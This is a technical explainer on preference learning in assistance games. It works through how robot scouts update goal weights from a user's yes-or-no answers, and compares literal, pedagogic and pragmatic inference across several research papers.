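The game's board has 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts start from a base in the bottom right corner and must find a safe path to a destination in the top left. A tile stays hidden until a scout comes close enough to sense its contents. The speed score depends on how long the scouts take to reach the destination. The scouts earn the bomb score by investigating loops of devices joined by wires, the mapping score by uncovering tiles, and the salvage score by collecting gold bricks.

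The user plays the scouts' commander, who sees the score on each goal, the true weights of the four goals, and the map as the scouts uncover it, but cannot move the scouts. *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022), a doctoral thesis that covers the same game, gives the overall score as the weighted sum of the four goal scores.

Yuan and colleagues wrote seven sets of weights and gave each user one at random. Four sets have a single dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and the last gives weight to every goal except salvage. The scouts don't use this list. They start with a weight of 0.25 for every goal and can end up at any four weights that add to 1.

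In each round of proposals, each of the three scouts proposes a route, which the user accepts or rejects. If the user accepts, the scout follows the route as far as the ground allows. If not, it picks a new route using the updated weights and goes ahead without asking again. Yuan and colleagues allowed only one set of proposals per round because a user who could keep refusing until the right route came up would in effect be controlling the scouts directly. The scouts also skip the proposals when they don't need to ask. A game has about 18 rounds, so they get about 54 yes-or-no answers from which to estimate three independent weights (the fourth is whatever remains).

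### From weights to proposals

A round in which the scouts make proposals runs as follows:

1. Draw a number of sample maps from the scouts' belief about the hidden tiles.
2. Take a shortlist of joint plans, each with one route per scout. Simulate every plan to the end of the game on the sample maps, and average its scores on the four goals.
3. Multiply these averages by the current weights, add them up, and choose the joint plan with the highest total.
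4. Show the user each scout's part of that plan as a separate proposal.
5. Read the three answers and update the weights.
6. Plan again with the new weights, keep to the accepted routes where possible, and make each scout's first move.

The shortlist is necessary because three scouts have (20 × 20)³, or 64 million, possible joint plans, by Yuan and colleagues' count. Their planner uses rules of thumb to select a manageable number. It can therefore miss the best plan even when the scouts' estimate of the weights is exactly right, so a user may reject a proposal for reasons unrelated to that estimate.

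In a small example with invented numbers, the shortlist has only two joint plans, which differ in whether the first scout detours to a suspicious circuit.

| Goal | With the detour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Bombs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Mapping | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Salvage | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total at 0.25 each | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

With equal weights the detour wins by 0.15, so the first scout proposes it.

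### Reading a yes or a no

The scouts treat each answer as a choice between two options, including the proposed route in the team's plan or leaving it out. Call the four differences in the table $\Delta$, and the four weights $w$. With two options, the Boltzmann formula reduces to a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\, w \cdot \Delta}}$$

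Here $w \cdot \Delta$ is the weighted total of the differences, 0.15 in the example, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. If this total is zero, the chance of acceptance is one half.

The published formula for $\Delta$ can cause problems for anyone copying the method with a longer shortlist. Yuan and colleagues calculate the score for including a route by adding the weighted totals of all shortlisted plans that contain it, and the score for excluding it by adding the totals of all the rest. The same formula appears in Gao's thesis and in another thesis on the project, Yuan (2022), *Communicative Learning*. Suppose each scout has five possible routes. Then 25 joint plans contain a given route and 100 do not. If every plan has a weighted total of 0.5, the sums are 12.5 and 50, and the formula predicts that the user will almost certainly refuse every proposal. Using averages instead of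 sums avoids this.

After the user answers, the scouts move the weights a short way in the direction that would have made that answer more likely:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \text{proj}\big(w + \eta\,\beta\,(m - p)\,\Delta\big)$$

In this formula, $m$ is 1 if the user accepted and 0 if they refused, $p$ is the chance of acceptance that the scouts had calculated, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. After a step, the weights usually no longer add up to 1. The projection, written "proj", replaces them with the nearest set of non-negative weights that adds up to 1. It shifts all four weights by the same amount, unless that would make one negative. When three answers arrive together, the scouts add up the three steps and project once.

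With $\beta = 4$ and $\eta = 0.1$, also invented values, the scouts estimate a 0.65 chance that the user will accept the detour, since $4 \times 0.15 = 0.6$ and the logistic function of 0.6 is about 0.65. If the user accepts, each weight changes by $0.1 \times 4 \times 0.35$, or about 0.14, times the corresponding difference. The weights become 0.19, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.25, which add up to about 1.085, so the projection subtracts 0.021 from each. If the user refuses, each weight changes by about −0.26 times the corresponding difference, and the projection adds 0.039 to each.

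| | Speed | Bombs | Mapping | Salvage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After acceptance | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| After refusal | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The salvage weight changes even though the detour doesn't affect salvage, because the weights must add up to a fixed total. In effect, the projection compares each goal's difference with the average of the four. A route that improved every score equally would be equally good for every possible user, and it would leave the weights unchanged whatever the user answered.

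The refusal moves the weights almost twice as far as the acceptance because of the factor $(m - p)$. The scouts had already put the chance of a yes at 0.65, so a yes mostly confirms their weights, and the factor has a size of only 0.35, compared with 0.65 for a no. Since the scouts propose the plan that is best by their own estimate, they usually expect a yes, so a refusal usually corrects the weights more than an acceptance does.

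A mistaken refusal therefore does more damage than a mistaken acceptance, but is easy to repair. Suppose the user clicks "reject" by accident and the bomb weight drops to 0.08. The scouts then give the same detour a 46% chance. If they propose it again and the user accepts, the bomb weight returns to 0.22.

The order of the answers also affects the estimate. If the user accepts this detour twice and then refuses it, the bomb weight rises to 0.41 and then falls to 0.20. If the refusal comes first, the weight ends at 0.32. Bayes' rule would give the same result for either order. With a fixed learning rate, recent answers count for more, which helps when the user's priorities change during a mission but keeps the estimate swinging when the user is merely inconsistent. A lower learning rate reduces the swings, but the scouts then learn more slowly, and they have only about 18 rounds.

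Unlike Bayes' rule, this method also keeps only one set of weights, with no probabilities for the alternatives. The starting estimate of 0.25 for each of the four goals could therefore mean either that the user values them equally or that the scouts have no information about the user. To represent this uncertainty, the robots would need to keep a probability distribution over many possible sets of weights, which takes more computation.

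The units of the scores can also distort the update. If the designer scores bombs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the bomb difference becomes 8, and the scouts predict a yes with more than 99.9% probability. An acceptance then gives them almost no information, and one refusal drops the bomb weight to zero. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, criticise earlier user models for depending on scale in this way. Their method can assume a fixed probability that the user's answer fits the user's weights, however much the options differ. This is more robust, but it treats close and obvious choices as equally easy.

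The inference described so far takes the user's feedback literally. The scouts' full method adds a second part for users who choose their answers in order to teach.

### When different users would give the same answers

Some proposals reveal almost nothing about the user. Suppose the scouts keep offering to inspect circuits that lie on their route anyway, so that each proposal adds 0.6 to the bomb score and changes nothing else. Users with bomb weights of 0.01 and 0.9 should both accept, because accepting lowers no other score. But with the same settings as before, ten acceptances in a row raise the logistic formula's estimate of the bomb weight from 0.25 to 0.69, as if the user cared a great deal about bombs.

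This problem is easy to spot in a log of the game, because the user accepts nearly everything and the differences are zero for all goals but one. The other three weights also stay exactly equal, at 0.10 each after the ten acceptances, because no answer has distinguished between them. To find out how much bombs matter, the scouts have to propose an inspection that sacrifices something the user might want to keep.

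Proposals with real trade-offs narrow the weights down without settling them. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) turns each answer into an inequality. If a user who makes no mistakes accepts the detour in the example, then

$$0.8\,w_{\text{bombs}} + 0.2\,w_{\text{mapping}} \geq 0.4\,w_{\text{speed}}$$

Many sets of weights satisfy this. More answers add more inequalities, but on any one map a range of weights may lead to the same plan.

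Wilde, Kulić and Smith call such a range an equivalence region. In their setting, the operator of an industrial site draws areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits on a map, and a robot learns how much each rule matters by asking the operator to choose between pairs of paths. The robot keeps a probability for each region instead of for each set of weights. If part of a region favours one path and part favours the other, the robot treats the operator's answer as no evidence for or against that region. In simulations of industrial sites, this method learned faster than a leading method that worked with the weights directly.

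Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, also argue that robots waste questions when they try to learn the exact value of every weight in a reward. Their method asks only about differences that would change the robot's behaviour, such as how it ranks its options. It outperformed the standard approach in a synthetic test, an assistive robotics task and a language task. Errors in the weights therefore don't always matter. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) makes the same point about testing, and judges learned weights by how good the resulting path is for the user.

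For the scouts, though, two sets of weights that lead to the same plan now may lead to different plans later. Suppose one user puts 0.7 on bombs and 0.1 on salvage, another puts 0.5 on bombs and 0.3 on salvage, and both put 0.1 on each other goal. While there is no gold nearby, both want the detour to the circuit. Then the scouts find a seam of gold that they can reach by skipping part of an inspection, which loses 0.4 on bombs and gains 0.8 on salvage. This change lowers the plan's value by 0.20 for the first user and raises it by 0.04 for the second.

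A designer can spot this kind of ambiguity by looking for a column of zeros in the log. If no proposal so far has changed the salvage score, any change in the salvage weight comes from the rule that the weights add up to 1. When the ambiguity is less obvious, the designer can fit weights to the same answers from several starting points. If the results are far apart but predict the answers equally well, the answers are not enough to choose between them. The designer can then check whether those sets of weights would lead to different plans for the ground ahead. If they would not, the robots do not need to ask the user more questions.

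### A goal missing from the list

When users care about something that isn't among the robot's goals, the robot may instead change the weights of the goals it has. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give the example of a robot arm working beside a person. The person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot's goals don't include distance from people. The push also happens to bring the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table.

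The same thing can happen to the scouts if the user cares most about getting all three of them back. This user refuses any route that passes close to a live bomb. Such routes often lead to circuits, so the scouts lower the bomb weight (to 0.08 after the first refusal in the example). They then avoid all circuits, even those they could inspect safely.

Bobu and colleagues detect irrelevant corrections by measuring wasted effort. They calculate the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the task features in the robot's model. If the person pushed much harder than that, or mostly sideways, the correction was probably about something else, and the robot learns little from it. They had 12 people correct a moving arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup it held, and then varied which of these features the model included. The estimated rationality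 parameter was significantly higher when the model included the feature being corrected, and close to zero when it did not. Corrections to a missing feature still changed the features in the model, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned the wrong thing.

Clicking "reject" takes the same effort whatever the reason, so the scouts cannot apply this test to a single answer. They can instead look for a pattern across many answers, using the more general method in Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. This method estimates the rationality parameter together with the weights. If the estimate is low for every possible set of weights, the answers seem random, either because the user is careless or because the list of goals is incomplete.

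The test can fail to detect that a goal is missing from the scouts' list. Suppose the scouts have proposed detours like the one in the example ten times, and the user refused the five that passed near a live bomb. One explanation is a rationality parameter of zero. But weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.2 for bombs, 0.2 for mapping and 0.1 for salvage fit just as well, because they make the detour's gains and losses cancel exactly, so a reliable user would be indifferent. The scouts would then find no problem with their list. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing goal for slight noise until it has received a lot more input. The input also has to be varied, since ten more detours of the same kind would leave the scouts with the same two explanations.

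The clearest sign in the log is a pair of proposals with nearly the same four differences but opposite answers. A careless user also produces such pairs, but their refusals follow no pattern. If a goal is missing, the refused proposals share something that the robots do not score, here the nearness of a live bomb. If the user's priorities change, one set of weights fits the answers up to some point in the mission and a different set fits them afterwards. Wilde and colleagues mention a warehouse operator whose preferences depend on the day of the week. The robot would treat this operator's answers as erratic, but sorting them by date would show the reason.

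### Three proposals, one decision

Yuan and colleagues multiply together the probabilities of the user's answers to the three proposals, which assumes that the user's opinion of one scout's route doesn't depend on the other two. The differences in $\Delta$ partly account for teamwork, because the scouts simulate joint plans. But these differences cover everything the other scouts might do, while the user sees what the other two have just proposed.

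Suppose two scouts propose to approach the same circuit from opposite sides, in case one way is blocked. The user cares about bombs but thinks one scout is enough, so they accept the first proposal and refuse the second. If both proposals have the differences in the example, the refusal outweighs the acceptance. The team then lowers the bomb weight from 0.25 to 0.17, even though the user has just sent a scout to inspect a bomb.

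Users have good reason to judge proposals together, because a team's results often differ greatly from the sum of what its members would achieve alone. Teo (2026), in *Pairwise Approximation Can Select the Wrong Multi-Robot Plan*, measured this for four simulated robots that explore a building and pass their maps back to a base, by replaying each plan with every possible subset of the robots. In one plan, the shares of the map that the robots would have delivered alone add up to 250%, while the team delivered 79%. The figures differ so much because the robots covered much of the same ground.

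A bad estimate of a plan's value can still lead to a good choice of plan. Adding up the four robots' separate results picked the best of eight plans on six of seven maps, and on four of seven with a second collection of plans. A more complex score that also used the results for every pair of robots chose a worse plan on six of the seven maps in both collections, and in the worst case lost a third of the map. Errors are harmless if they affect all the plans about equally. Scouts that read each answer separately may likewise choose reasonable plans for a while, even as their weights drift away from the user's.

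A designer can check whether a user is judging the proposals together by comparing the answers within each round. If two similar proposals each have a 65% chance of acceptance and the user judges them separately, the user should accept both about 42% of the time, refuse both about 12%, and accept just one about 46%. A user who accepts exactly one in nearly every round is avoiding duplication. Another sign is that the user accepts a route in one round but refuses a very similar one in another, when the main difference is what the other scouts had proposed.

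Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith (2021), in *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring*, avoid the problem by asking the user to rank complete plans for a fleet of robots. The scouts could similarly ask for a single yes or no to all three routes together. They would then get one answer per round instead of three, and after a refusal they would not know which route the user objected to.

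## Treating the user's feedback as teaching

A user who knows that the scouts learn from every answer may have reason to refuse a plan that the user likes. Suppose the user's true weights are 0.40 for speed, 0.30 for bombs, 0.20 for mapping and 0.10 for salvage, but the scouts' estimates are 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. The scouts propose the same detour as before, which loses 0.4 on speed and gains 0.8 on bombs and 0.2 on mapping. By the user's own weights, the detour is worth 0.12 more than going straight on, so a user who judged only the plan would probably accept it. But accepting would raise the scouts' bomb weight to 0.63, further from the true value, while refusing would lower it to 0.37. Early in the game, that correction may be worth more to the user than the detour.

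Researchers call a user "pedagogic" if the user chooses actions partly to teach the robots. A robot that allows for this interprets the user's feedback pragmatically, considering what the user could have said as well as what they did say. Yuan and colleagues compare this to hearing someone say they like warm coffee and concluding that they don't like it hot, because otherwise they would have said "hot". A robot that interprets feedback literally treats each answer only as a judgement of the plan.

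### Why demonstrating as if alone is a poor way to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some assistance games, a user who acts as if no robot were watching gets a worse result than one who teaches. In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, but only the person knows $\theta$.

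If $\theta$ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so a person working alone makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50, so the person would have lost 0.02 on their own items and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

The same arithmetic gives the best rule for the person. Starting with two staples leads to a total of 92 staples, worth $92(1-\theta)$, and starting with one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. The person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone working alone would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

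Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated users who steered a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. A user who acted as if alone went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teaching user visited the other good areas too. Over 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot learned more from the teaching user on every measure. It learned best when it assumed the user was fairly reliable but not perfect. A perfect user would take the same path for many rewards, so a robot that expects perfection can't tell those rewards apart.

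### Solving for both sides at once

If the user anticipates how the robot will read an action, the robot should anticipate that too, and the user should then allow for the robot's anticipation, and so on without end. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoid this regress by looking for a fixed point, where the user's way of choosing and the robot's way of reading already fit each other. Leaving out the state of the world and the robot's own action, the two rules are:

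$$P(a \mid \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(b,a;\theta)} \qquad\qquad b'(\theta) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

The first is the Boltzmann model of the user, and the second is Bayes' rule for the robot's belief $b$. They differ from literal inference in $Q$, the total reward the team can expect if the user takes action $a$. $Q$ includes the benefit of a better-informed robot, so it depends on the new belief $b'$. But $b'$ depends on $P$, and $P$ depends on $Q$. Fisac and colleagues find values that satisfy both rules at once by working backwards from the end of the game.

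Researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen. In one case, the user wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the user does nothing. A user who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot concludes that the user wants soup. The literal robot sees the same actions but never infers this.

The pragmatic robot and a teaching user cooked the right dish 97% of the time when there were four recipes and the rationality parameter $\beta$ was 5, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a user who ignored its inferences. With very unreliable users ($\beta = 1$), the rates were 29% and 24%. The simulated users behaved exactly as each robot expected, so these figures show what teaching could achieve, but not whether people teach this way.

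There can also be more than one fixed point. If a user presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, the natural code matches the colours, but the reverse code works just as well if both the user and the robot expect it. Fisac and colleagues leave open how a robot should find out which code its user is using.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made such games much faster to solve. The older method considered every possible rule for what the user would do under each goal. With eight possible answers and seven sets of weights, there are $8^7$, or about 2.1 million, rules for every robot action. The new method uses the fact that the user knows the goal. Once the planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each user action, it can calculate the user's best action for each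 goal directly, so it only has to search over the robot's actions.

In a cooking game with three recipes, the new method cut the time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory. The new method also works with any model in which the user's choices depend on how valuable each action is, so the user doesn't have to be perfectly rational.

In these solutions, a user who wanted soup prepared tomatoes, and one who wanted a sandwich waited. Waiting achieves nothing by itself, but the robot learned from it that the user did not want soup.

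The games were still small. The method solved a Mars rover game with four rocks and a 25-square grid within two hours. Games as large as the scout game, which has 400 tiles and three robots, need either an approximate planner such as AssistanceZero or a simpler update.

### The two-part update in the scout game

Yuan and colleagues chose a simpler update, which they describe in terms of theory of mind, the ability to model what someone else believes and wants. At level 1, the scouts model only the user's opinion of their plans, which gives the literal update described in the previous section. At level 2, they also model what the user believes about the scouts, and assume that the user expects a literal update. The method stops at level 2 because people seem able to manage about this much nested reasoning.

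After the user has answered the three proposals, the update has four steps:

1. Work out the literal step for each of the eight possible combinations of answers.
2. Give each combination a probability, which is higher the closer its step would bring the estimate to the user's true weights.
3. Take the literal step for the answers the user actually gave.
4. Add a correction, based on how that step differs from the average step over all eight combinations.

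Write $m$ for a combination of answers and $g(m)$ for the direction of its literal step, which is $\beta(m_i - p_i)\Delta_i$ added up over the three proposals. The learning rate is $\eta$, and $w^*$ stands for the true weights. The probability in the second step is then

$$q(m) = \frac{e^{-\beta_2 \lVert w + \eta\, g(m) - w^* \rVert^2}}{\sum_{m'} e^{-\beta_2 \lVert w + \eta\, g(m') - w^* \rVert^2}}$$

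and the whole update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \text{proj}\Big(w + \eta\, g(m) + 2\beta_2\eta^2\big(g(m) - \textstyle\sum_{m'} q(m')\,g(m')\big)\Big)$$

The second rationality parameter, $\beta_2$, measures how reliably the user picks the most instructive answer. In the opening example, let $\beta = 4$ and $\eta = 0.1$ as before, and let $\beta_2 = 10$. If the detour is the only proposal, the literal model gives a 38% chance that the user will refuse it, while the teaching model gives 87%.

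The scouts can't calculate $q$ exactly, because they don't know $w^*$. Yuan and colleagues use a stand-in, the weights that the literal update has just produced from the user's actual answer. In the example, this has the following effect (rows may not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding):

| | Speed | Bombs | Mapping | Salvage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's true weights | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
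| Scouts' estimate before the answer | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After acceptance, literal update | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| After refusal, literal update | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| After refusal, with the correction | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The correction makes the literal step almost half as long again, and here it brings the estimate closer to the truth.

It can't do much more than that when there is only one proposal. The stand-in for the truth is wherever the user's answer leads, so that answer always looks like the best lesson available. The correction then always pushes in the same direction as the literal step, even if that step was a mistake. For instance, after the accidental refusal in the previous section, the full update would lower the bomb weight to zero instead of 0.08.

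Raising $\beta_2$ too far can weaken the correction. In this example, the correction is near its largest when $\beta_2$ is 10 and almost disappears when $\beta_2$ is 100. At 100, $q$ gives nearly all its probability to the user's actual answer, which leaves nothing to compare that answer with.

With several proposals, the correction can also change the balance between them, but it does not account for users who judge proposals together. In the earlier example, the user sends only one of two scouts to the same circuit. If there is no third proposal, the steps for accepting both and for refusing both differ from the actual step by equal amounts in opposite directions. The average step then equals the actual step, so the correction is zero and the bomb weight still drops to 0.17.

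Yuan and colleagues varied the scouts' explanations in their experiment, but every user's scouts used the same update. The results therefore don't show how much the correction added to literal learning.

### Where the update comes from

*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) gives better evidence about the correction, which Yuan, Zhou and colleagues developed for a teacher who picks examples for a learning program. In each round, the teacher picks from a small batch the example that would bring an ordinary learner closest to the right answer. The ordinary learner treats this example as if it had come up at random, while the teacher-aware learner also compares it with the examples the teacher passed over.

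Yuan, Zhou and colleagues proved that in a single round the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress as the ordinary one, under conditions that include the following. The example must look like the best choice by the learner's own estimate, its advantage over the runner-up must point towards the truth, and $\beta_2$ must be large enough. If the examples are also spread evenly, and a learner who is ahead before the best lesson is still ahead after it, the teacher-aware learner converges no more slowly overall, up to a small error. Neither result shows that the teacher-aware learner is faster. A very large $\beta_2$ shrinks the correction to almost nothing, so the first result is partly a proof that a small enough correction does no harm.

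The experiments showed a much larger benefit. With a programmed teacher and batches of 20 examples, the teacher-aware learner clearly beat the ordinary one at regression, image classification, simplifying equations and inferring rewards on a grid. It did so even when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had not chosen. For each task, the researchers used the largest $\beta_2$ that still left some probability on more than one example.

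People then took the place of the programmed teacher. Each person saw a map of 25 squares, the learner's current estimate of the reward on each square, and ten arrows, each showing which way to go from a different square. They picked the arrow they thought would help most, and taught the same map to both learners. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better than the other on every map, though not as well as it had with the programmed teacher. When the teacher chose arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner gained nothing from assuming that the teacher was helping it.

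These people had two advantages over the scouts' user. They could see what the learner currently believed, and their only task was to teach. The scouts' user has to work out from the proposals what the scouts have got wrong, while also completing a mission.

### A goal that the user cannot get across

A literal reading can leave the user with no way to correct the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* ("corrigible" means open to correction), where a user and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the user and then the robot each add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side of the stack, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. The user wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2.

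The literal robot assumes that the user builds as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must place their block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape could just as well start at the side or on top. If the user places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.33$$

For any starting belief $b$, the result is $2b/(1+b)$. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. A more reliable user can't raise it, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one. At 0.33, the robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes that shape. If the user starts on top instead, only the tall shape fits, and the robot completes it with a block at the side. The robot builds the wrong shape whatever the user does, as it does for any starting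 belief below one third.

The pragmatic robot models the user as teaching a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. With a rationality parameter of 1, the literal robot would respond to a block at the side by placing its own at the side 34% of the time, and to a block on top by placing its own on top 12% of the time. Both responses are mistakes if the user wants the tall shape, so that user does better to start on top, where a mistake is less likely. A user who wants the wide shape still does better to start at the side. Because the two shapes now have different first moves, a block at the side makes the pragmatic robot certain that the user wants the wide shape, and it completes that shape.

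The robot becomes certain only if it assumes that the user always picks the better move. In this example, its belief would rise to 0.95 if its user model had a rationality parameter of 10, and to 0.71 if the parameter were 5. With a parameter of 2, its belief would reach only 0.42, and the robot would still build the tall shape.

The signal also depends on the imagined robot making mistakes. With the settings above, a user who wants the tall shape gains 0.44 points on average by starting on top. If the imagined robot had a rationality parameter of 10, the gain would be less than 0.003, and a real user would be unlikely to act on so small a difference.

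Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, with perfectly rational players, this single round of reasoning gives the best possible solution to the whole game under two conditions:

- Every goal has its own teaching actions, and none of them is also a best action for another goal.
- Teaching costs nothing, so the team can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

Their algorithm checks both conditions, in a time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of user and robot actions.

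When one action is best for two goals, it can rule out other goals but can't distinguish between those two. If a robot gives three goals probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the user's action is the single best one for each of the first two, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The algorithm then reports that the game does not qualify. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work a version that would resolve the remaining doubt over several steps.

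The scout game fails the first condition because eight combinations of answers cannot distinguish every possible set of weights. It can also fail the second, as in the opening example, where the user has to put a good detour at risk to teach the scouts about bombs.

### Users who do not teach as expected

A pragmatic robot can make serious mistakes with a user who isn't teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared the mistake of reading a teaching user literally with that of reading a literal user pragmatically. They proved that the second is at least as harmful as the first in any game where the user and robot share the same reward.

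The proof takes three steps. A teaching user does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is designed to be that user's best partner. A teaching user also does at least as well as a literal user when the robot is literal, because teaching is meant to improve on acting alone. Finally, a literal user does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is that user's best partner. Together, these steps rank all four pairs, with a literal user and a pragmatic robot at the bottom.

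The block game shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 20% of users want the wide shape and 80% want the tall one, that the robots know this, and that nobody makes mistakes. The team then builds the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal user | 80% | 60% |
| Teaching user | 80% | 100% |

A literal user who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot takes this as a clear request for the wide shape. In this game, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of users teach. Malik and colleagues found a similar drop in their simulated kitchen. Their robots succeeded more than 90% of the time with users who taught, but only about 70% of the time with users who were rational but did not teach, and about 40% when those users also made mistakes.

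Papers on this subject number the levels of reasoning differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. For example, "R1" is the pragmatic robot in one paper and the literal robot in another.

| | Milli and Dragan | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | Yuan, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal user | H0 | H0 | (none) |
| Literal robot or learner | R0 | R1 | Level 0 |
| Teaching user | H1 | H2 | Level 1 |
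| Pragmatic robot or learner | R1 | R3 | Level 2 |

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved around a grid towards a goal. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from watching them, and also earned money for that person's points. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours, and sometimes went round in loops on safe tiles to show that they were safe.

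The pragmatic robot inferred the rewards significantly less well from people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did from people who were, as the proof predicts. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, though not significantly. It did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

One reason is that people differ. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the participants who weren't teaching, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's barely changed. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways that lowered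 the pragmatic robot's accuracy more.

A mixture of the literal and teaching models predicted people's moves far better than either alone, but the pragmatic robot inferred the rewards no better with it. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict actions better and still lead to worse inferences about goals. In the example, twice as many people have the second of two goals as have the first, but the robot assumes that both are equally common. The robot infers the goals worse with a model that has every action's frequency exactly right than with one that is wrong about the one action both groups take, because that error happens to offset the robot's mistaken assumption.

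The designer should therefore choose the $\beta_2$ that best helps the scouts recover known weights in test games, because how well the model predicts the user's clicks is a poor guide. The values tested should include $\beta_2 = 0$, which turns the correction off.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives its user more control, regardless of how accurate its model of the user is. The block game partly supports this. With the pragmatic robot, a user can always get the wide shape by starting at the side and the tall shape by starting on top. With the literal robot, no move produces the wide shape, so practice would not help. But users only benefit from this control if they know the code or have time to learn it. For a new user on a short mission, the 60% in the table may matter more. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support their argument with proofs and calculations but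 have not tested it with people.

The evidence from real users is therefore mixed. People helped the teacher-aware learner when they could see its estimate and choose from a short list, but a pragmatic robot gained nothing from people who taught by walking around a grid. Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which people cooked with a virtual robot. They found "encouraging evidence" that people teach, but describe the study as very preliminary. The scouts' user also chooses from a short list, which favours the correction, but sees the scouts' estimate only if the scouts explain it.

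### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

A robot could learn from experience how a user's actions signal the goal, instead of assuming that the user teaches in a particular way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a user and an assistant who play the same short game many times. In each round, the user sees the current goal and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both then see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The goal may change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do.

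Their measure of success is assistance regret:

$$\text{regret} = \alpha \times (\text{best possible total}) - (\text{actual total})$$

The best possible total is what the pair would have earned over all $T$ rounds with the best fixed code, which consists of one rule for how the user signals each goal and another for how the assistant responds to each signal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players with $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. The regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the pair earns at least 63% of the best possible total. If the two agree beforehand on how to announce changes of code, the regret grows no faster than about $T^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds would be 0.01 per round with this agreement and 0.1 without it.

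No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63% unless RP and NP, two classes of computing problems that most researchers believe are different, are the same.

In these algorithms, the user's side rarely changes its code, and the assistant's side adapts quickly when it does. The assistant needs information only about its own possible actions and the rewards it has received, so it doesn't need a model of the user as a teacher. But the guarantee holds only if the user also follows an algorithm that recalculates the best code from all the goals so far, and no one supervising robots at a bomb site will do that.

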